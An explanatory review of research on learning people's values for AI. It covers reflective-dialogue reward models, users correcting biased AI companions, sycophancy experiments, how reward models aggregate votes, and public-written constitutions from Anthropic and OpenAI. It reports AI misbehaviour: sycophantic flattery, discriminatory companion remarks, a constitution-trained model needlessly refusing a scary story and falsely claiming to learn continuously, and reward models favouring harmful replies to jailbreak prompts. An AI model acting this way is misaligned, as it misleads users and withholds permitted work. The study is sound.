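Blair and colleagues tested the system on 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 of them taught it their idea of respect in the orchard. In the second, nine taught it how a self-driving car should choose between harming different groups of people or animals. To save time, the researchers allowed only one round of reconsideration and one question about an uncertain case. Each person then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used some of these to test the reward models.

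The main comparison was with a system that showed examples and collected explanations but did not suggest features or invite reflection. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, using either each participant's labels separately or everyone's together. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's labels. The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing scores 50%.

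| Method | Respect in the orchard (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

In the orchard, reflection added 9 points, and the evidence for this gain is good (95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 points). The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, because people meant different things by respect. Between them, they judged it by 12 different features. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter, three people used seven features each, and only two participants used the same set.

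On the car dilemmas, reflection added 12 points, but with only nine participants the interval runs from 4 to 27. Simple networks did much better than the dialogue on these dilemmas. Participants agreed more with one another, with eight of the nine wanting to minimise casualties, and the networks received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers. When the networks had to work from pictures instead, the individual networks scored only 67%, though the shared network still scored 77%.

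Blair and colleagues stress that the dialogue needs few examples, four for the orchard and six for the cars, but it doesn't save the user time. Participants spent an average of 16 minutes on the orchard dialogue and 18 on the car dilemmas. At the speed they labelled scenarios, 30 labels would have taken about 8 minutes for the orchard and 7 for the cars. For the cars, labelling took less than half as long as the dialogue and gave a more accurate model. The dialogue was worth the extra time only for the orchard, where the value was vague and people disagreed about it.

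Even there, an accuracy of 68% means the reward model was wrong about roughly one episode in three. The researchers did not train an agent on these judgments, and an agent trained on them could learn to exploit the errors. The two papers name GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo as the language models they used. Both are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Users who correct their AI companions

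Some people tell chatbots what they value without any researcher asking them to. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They collected 77 social media posts complaining of discriminatory remarks by these chatbots and interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and tried to correct the chatbot. The interviewees had used AI companions for more than six months and spent at least five hours a week with them. Misogyny was the most common complaint (48 posts), followed by bias against LGBTQ+ people (30). One character told a user that it didn't have to listen to her because she was a woman.

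How people responded to a remark was related to how they explained it. Seventeen of the 20 described the companion as a machine with faulty training data, 11 as an actor stuck in a prejudiced role, and all 20 at some point as a child who had learned bad habits from other users. Fan and colleagues sorted the participants' corrections into seven strategies of three broad kinds.

| Kind of correction | What users did | How well they thought it worked |
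|---|---|---|
| Technical | Deleted, regenerated or rewrote replies; gave low ratings | The remarks often came back, and a single low rating seemed to do little |
| Argument | Reasoned with the companion, spoke gently or got angry | Patient teaching seemed to last longest, while anger could be exhausting and fail |
| Character | Edited the character's description, or stepped out of the role-play to object | An objection often brought a quick apology, but the bias could return |

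These are users' impressions over a short period, and nobody tested the strategies against each other. One participant's experience suggests that even successful teaching may not help other users. After many gentle conversations, the companion stopped making discriminatory remarks to her, but it made them again when she used a new account. Her correction was evidently stored only in her own chat history. Another participant gave low ratings in the hope of helping other users, but he had no way to check whether it worked.

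Users can also lose something they value when they correct a companion. Several people were reluctant to delete an offensive exchange because the companion would forget the happy conversations that came with it. One compared it to making a boyfriend forget months of shared memories over something he had said in anger. A developer who counted deletions as a sign of disapproval would therefore miss some of the people who felt most hurt.

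### What the diary keepers wanted to do

Arzberger and colleagues had 12 researchers keep diaries for two weeks. These researchers had less at stake emotionally, but they too had to work out what had bothered them. One asked a model for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American ones. Another asked for advice on protecting interviewees from distress and got the objection that avoiding people in a mental health crisis would exclude certain experiences from her study.

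In the workshops, many participants named research values such as integrity and reliability, while others named personal ones such as sustainability and care for people. They then chose images to describe how they would like to work with a model, and sketched controls for doing so. One participant wanted a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on, with a compass to redirect it. Another wanted sliders for trading one value against another. Many found sketching the controls hard, and some of the proposed controls had no clear function. Even with about three hours, a facilitator and their own examples to work from, people struggled to identify the values behind their complaints and turn them into instructions.

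They also didn't want to correct everything. Some proposed adjusting the model's behaviour or learning how it had reached an answer, but others thought it was legitimate not to use a model that fit them badly. One suggested a daily limit on use, and another wasn't interested in learning to write better prompts. The group most concerned with sustainability wanted to share the work, for example through a common library of efficient prompts. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that taking part should be optional, that systems should ask for users' input only when it is likely to matter, and that developers remain responsible for harm and for the system's defaults.

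### When people say one thing and reward another

A serious objection to value statements is that people describe ideals they don't live by. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, start from an international survey in which people asked what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. They then gave 398 people one of four versions of the same assistant. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other. About half the participants discussed questions such as a four-day working week, and the rest got feedback on emails they had written.

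On a quiz in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

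These results don't show that people who ask for the truth are deceiving themselves. Different people answered the survey and rated the assistants, so Naveed and Fain's comparison can't show how many individuals ask for one thing but rate another more highly. The raters also discussed opinions and emails, not the quiz questions on which the accuracy-first version did so much better, and their finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used. People may like the truth but dislike how an assistant delivers it. They also don't want unlimited flattery. Naveed and Fain found no significant preference for either sycophantic version over the ordinary one, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants slightly disliked a model that was more sycophantic than the ordinary one.

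The objection does mean that a developer can infer less from a statement. If 70% of people who value comfort would also ask Ana's assistant to correct them, because it sounds like the right thing to say, her request raises the probability that she values candour from 50% to only 53%. More specific questions could help. Someone who only admires honesty in general may hesitate when asked whether the assistant should point out a plot hole the night before a deadline.

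A developer who treats Ana's rating as her real preference and her statement as a pose is also assuming which behaviour is the mistake. Ana may ask for correction because she knows she will enjoy praise, just as Diana could ask her AI trainer in advance to overrule her when she was tired. An assistant that follows Ana's request will sometimes get worse ratings from her even though it is doing what she wants. But a developer who explains away all her reactions could end up ignoring her altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. Ana should therefore be able to withdraw her request as easily as she made it.

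### Answers that depend on the question

The wording of a question and the person asking it can also change the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1983 in which the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values. Blair and colleagues' system also proposes features that the user may never have considered. Five of the 21 people in the orchard study reconsidered their idea of respect after seeing its suggestions. Seven went back to judge the first examples again.

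This also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so if the system had persuaded someone that picking up garbage is respectful, its reward model would be scored as accurate for predicting a view the system had helped create. The system without reflection had no such advantage. Some of the 9-point gain may therefore come from changing people's definitions. The study had no group that labelled scenarios without first going through the dialogue.

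Blair and colleagues reply that in an unfamiliar situation, people often have no finished preference for an interviewer to distort. Hardly anyone has a settled view on how software should pick apples respectfully, and people form one by looking at cases and considering reasons. They therefore see a suggestion that makes someone think again as part of finding out what that person values. Their reply is good when the person can explain the new view and still holds it later. It is less convincing when the person accepts whatever the system proposes. A single language model interviewing millions of users could also nudge them all toward the same definition.

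A developer can check for this by randomly varying the suggestions and the order of the examples, and by asking some people again a week later. If two people who started with similar views end up with different ones because they saw different suggestions, the system is supplying the values itself. Ratings have a similar problem, because the bias toward agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in them also depends partly on how a developer collects them. A written statement at least leaves a record of the question, so others can see whether it was leading.

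### Who has to do the correcting

Asking people what they value also takes up their time, and the people with the most to correct are often those the system has treated worst. One of Fan and colleagues' participants argued with an AI companion for hours about its sexism, failed to change it and was left mentally and physically exhausted. Another had complained to the developers many times and saw no sign that they were listening. Fan and colleagues worry that companies could use users' efforts as an excuse not to fix their products. They also expect people with more technical knowledge or emotional energy to take part more, so a system that learns from corrections might serve everyone else less well.

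They propose keeping participation voluntary and combining it with work by experts, who can set firm limits on what a companion may say and give users better tools. This meets the objection only if a company acts on the complaints. If one user reports that a character insults disabled people, the developer can test the character, fix it for everyone and tell the user what changed, so that the next disabled user doesn't have to have the same argument. Personal correction is better suited to matters on which users reasonably differ, such as how blunt Ana's assistant should be. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes be better to limit or withdraw a harmful system than to keep asking its users to repair it.

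Even willing users have limited patience. An interview about one value in one small orchard took 16 minutes, so at that rate covering 20 values would take more than five hours. A developer could reserve such interviews for vague values that matter a great deal to the user, and use ratings or defaults for the rest. A group could also share the work by agreeing on principles for everyone, but to write a principle about respect, it would have to choose among the many definitions that 21 people gave in the orchard.

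## Letting the public write the rules

A separate reward model for each person can reflect that person's idea of respect, but a company that wants one set of rules for everyone has to combine people's judgements. Different sensible ways of combining the same judgements can lead to different rules.

Suppose 100 users compare three styles of answer. Sixty of them rank the styles A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. Now suppose each user instead gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last.

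| Style | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 users prefer A to B. If C, which has no chance of winning, were removed from the list, A would win. There is still a case for B, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 users rank A last. Choosing a method requires a value judgment about how much last-place rankings should matter.

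### How a reward model counts votes

A developer who trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons has chosen a method of combining their preferences, perhaps without noticing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained without information about who made each comparison ranks answers by a points count like the one above, known as the Borda count. The proof assumes that the developer fits the Bradley–Terry model from the first section to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

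In the example, B wins all its comparisons with C and 40% of those with A, an average of 70%. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

With real training data, the developer influences the result by choosing which answers to show. If users seldom see C, the reward model will learn mostly from comparisons of A and B, and A may win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that elections also differ in having a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless variations and changes while the developer is still collecting votes.

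Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 wealthy students and gives 50 units to each of 20 poorer students. It does far more good than harm (1,000 units against 80), but 80 of the 100 students prefer the answer that leaves it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking people how strongly they feel would help, but would also give the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which the researchers think could be dangerous.

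People can also manipulate a points count by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 people who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's total falls to 119 and A wins with 120.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, wider where people disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A version of the new model that used the low end of each range did so on 13%, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. Developers can use such a model to find where people disagree, but someone still has to decide whose view should prevail.

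### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Another approach is to ask people for rules instead of ratings. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares pairs of replies using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Its choices replace people's judgements about harm in training. Anthropic normally chooses the constitution, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked members of the public to write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, in which the researchers made decisions at every stage, and the model they trained with the resulting constitution.

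| Stage | Outcome | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 US adults | Which country to ask, and how familiar with AI people had to be |
| Proposals and votes | 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes | Which 21 statements to show as a start |
| Moderation | 275 statements left | Which statements were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant |
| Selection | Statements covering 95 ideas | How to measure agreement and where to draw the line |
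| Rewriting | 75 principles | Which statements to merge and how to word them |

The participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. They did not have to use Anthropic's products, but they had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Trial runs without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but the filter required much more than having heard of it.

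People voted on one another's statements on Polis, a website for large group discussions, by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could add a statement of their own after 30 votes. The software then sorted participants into groups who had voted alike, and found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

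$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g, s).$$

This score, called group-aware consensus, is meant to prevent a large group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 80% of participants support it, but it scores only 0.54. To get into the constitution, a statement had to score at least 0.723, which takes about 85% agreement in each group, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous.

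The researchers set that threshold to match the length of an existing document, not according to a theory of consent. The constitution Anthropic was using for Claude contained 95 distinct ideas, so they accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They weren't changing the training method and feared it might fail with a constitution of a different length.

The two constitutions share roughly half their concepts. The public constitution puts more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid. It leaves out two statements that split the groups, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Most other statements caused little conflict, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of common ground. But vague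 statements are also easy to agree on. Under one of the 75 principles, the model should choose the response "that has the most good qualities", and under another, the most "acceptable" one.

### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
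|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |

The bias test uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, to measure whether the model relies on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. Raters also saw a barely significant difference in how harmful the two models were. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means raters would favour one model in about 53% of comparisons, but the paper labels that score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

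This is good evidence that the public's rules didn't make the model less capable, and some evidence that they made it fairer. It doesn't show that any gain in fairness came from having the public write the rules, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same principle about disability and presumably got the same result. The experiment supports the performance argument for participation described in the first section, but not the legitimacy argument.

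The models also differed on contentious subjects. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the other said it had no view. Asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public's model said yes and the other declined to discuss it. On questions from political opinion surveys, however, the public's model matched the views of Americans of every political leaning 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Their participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which is different from one that shares their views.

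Some of the public's rules had effects that their supporters may not have wanted. One principle favours the response that is "least scary", and when a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model refused. Another favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When someone asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly said that it didn't learn from experience. The public constitution also calls for truthfulness several times, but nobody had asked participants which principle should take priority when two conflict.

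Two of the researchers wrote many of these test questions to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur. The study also didn't measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than propose rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained the rankings. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models.

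People agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. This suggests that they broadly accept the rules, but OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

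Researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new text clarifies that such content is for a broad audience and may concern a particular politician, party or campaign.

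OpenAI did not adopt two changes that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said matched its own intentions but needed more research and safeguards. In October, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the company had said it would allow erotica and that its chief executive was defending the decision against critics.

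The refusal on political targeting shows why a company might not want to be bound by such a survey. Participants judged one reply at a time, and a persuasive message that looks harmless on its own can do damage when a campaign sends a million versions. But OpenAI never asked participants whether that risk would change their minds. It also didn't show them the final proposals, so nobody checked that the new text matched what they meant.

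In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, which includes the criteria that the same participants gave for judging replies. The full collection has around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. Criteria that participants wrote themselves were also at a disadvantage, because no other participant had the chance to rate them.

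The short version, which drops the conflicting criteria, predicted people's choices about as well as the full one. In a follow-up with 982 raters, the reply with the higher score won a little over 60% of comparisons under either version. That average would barely change even if the short version predicted a small group's choices much less accurately. Hitzig and colleagues offer the collection as a research tool and state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

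### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that voting on short statements is the wrong way to combine values. Two people who endorse "be honest" may mean different things by it, and looking for statements that everybody accepts favours vague ones. In work partly funded by OpenAI, they propose instead a "moral graph", which maps which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation.

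The trial had 500 American participants, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed them about what they would focus on when responding. If someone began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own life. The interview ended with a card listing what the person would look for, such as ways to help the girl make her own decision, or people with more life experience whom she could talk to.

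Participants then read short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest value for a situation, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, support for A also raises D's score, even if it comes from people who never considered D.

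This gives a minority with relevant experience a way to win. Among participants who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was what the researchers call "informed autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and that value came up in only 22% of 60 conversations.

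The researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. Participants also rated the process above two Polis discussions that the researchers ran for comparison, one of them a repeat of Anthropic's.

The main weakness is the stories, which GPT-4 wrote under instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who agrees may be recognising wisdom or responding to a well-told story, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they need more work to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing people a second story in which someone's values change in the opposite direction. If many people call both changes wise, the arrows reflect the storytelling. The researchers had also not yet trained a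 model on the graph, so its effect on a chatbot's behaviour was unknown.

### Who is missing, and who gets outvoted

A random sample of about 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share of the population that holds a view to within roughly 3 percentage points. It is too small to show much about a group that makes up 1% of the population, which would have about ten members in the sample. Anthropic's exercise also left out everyone outside the United States. OpenAI's covered more countries but required English, which excluded many of the people whose experience of a chatbot is likely to differ most.

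Still, these samples are better in one respect than the thumbs-up ratings in earlier sections, because the organisers chose whom to ask. Feedback on a live product comes from whoever chooses to give it, and a few enthusiasts can supply much of it, as they did with Cobot. However, the organisers' samples can include people who have never used the system and may not know what goes wrong with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method requires more than a majority, but it protects only groups large enough for the software to detect, and the software found two. Suppose 5% of participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Even if they all belong to the smaller of the two groups, about 86% of that group still agrees, and the statement passes easily. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes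 down by demographic group, to protect privacy, and the recruitment company could not track race. Their results therefore can't show whether most members of an ethnic group opposed a principle that passed.

Majorities can be considerate of minorities. Most of the people who voted for a principle on access for people with disabilities were presumably not disabled, and Anthropic's constitution had no such principle. But minorities shouldn't have to depend on this. One safeguard is to fix certain rights in advance and let the public vote only on the other rules. Another is to recruit extra people from groups that a rule would particularly affect and report their votes separately. Where people simply want different things, as with styles A and B, the developer may not need a single rule and can let users choose.

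### Who has the final say

Authority, in Coyne's sense, requires that the raters be a random or representative group and probably that the designers have agreed to be bound by their decisions. Anthropic's participants came reasonably close to representing American adults who follow news about AI. Anthropic told them they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", which is much weaker than a promise to follow their decisions. OpenAI reviewed its participants' wishes internally and kept the right to reject them. By Coyne's standard, both companies consulted the public without giving it authority.

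OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, especially rules that applied across the whole platform. Many of these rules exist to prevent serious harm, so there is good reason to be careful with them, but this caution gives the public the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

A company could give up some of this discretion without accepting every popular proposal. Before consulting the public, it could publish the level of support a rule needs and promise to adopt any rule that reaches it, unless an outside panel finds the rule unlawful or dangerous. It could also train a trial model on the rules and let participants use it before a final vote. People who had asked for the least scary response, for example, would see that their rule also excludes ghost stories, and could change the wording.

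A second vote would also help because circumstances change. In 2023, the moderators removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that a chatbot couldn't report anything. An agent with access to email could now do so, and a company might want the public to judge whether it should report its own user, but participants gave their input only once.
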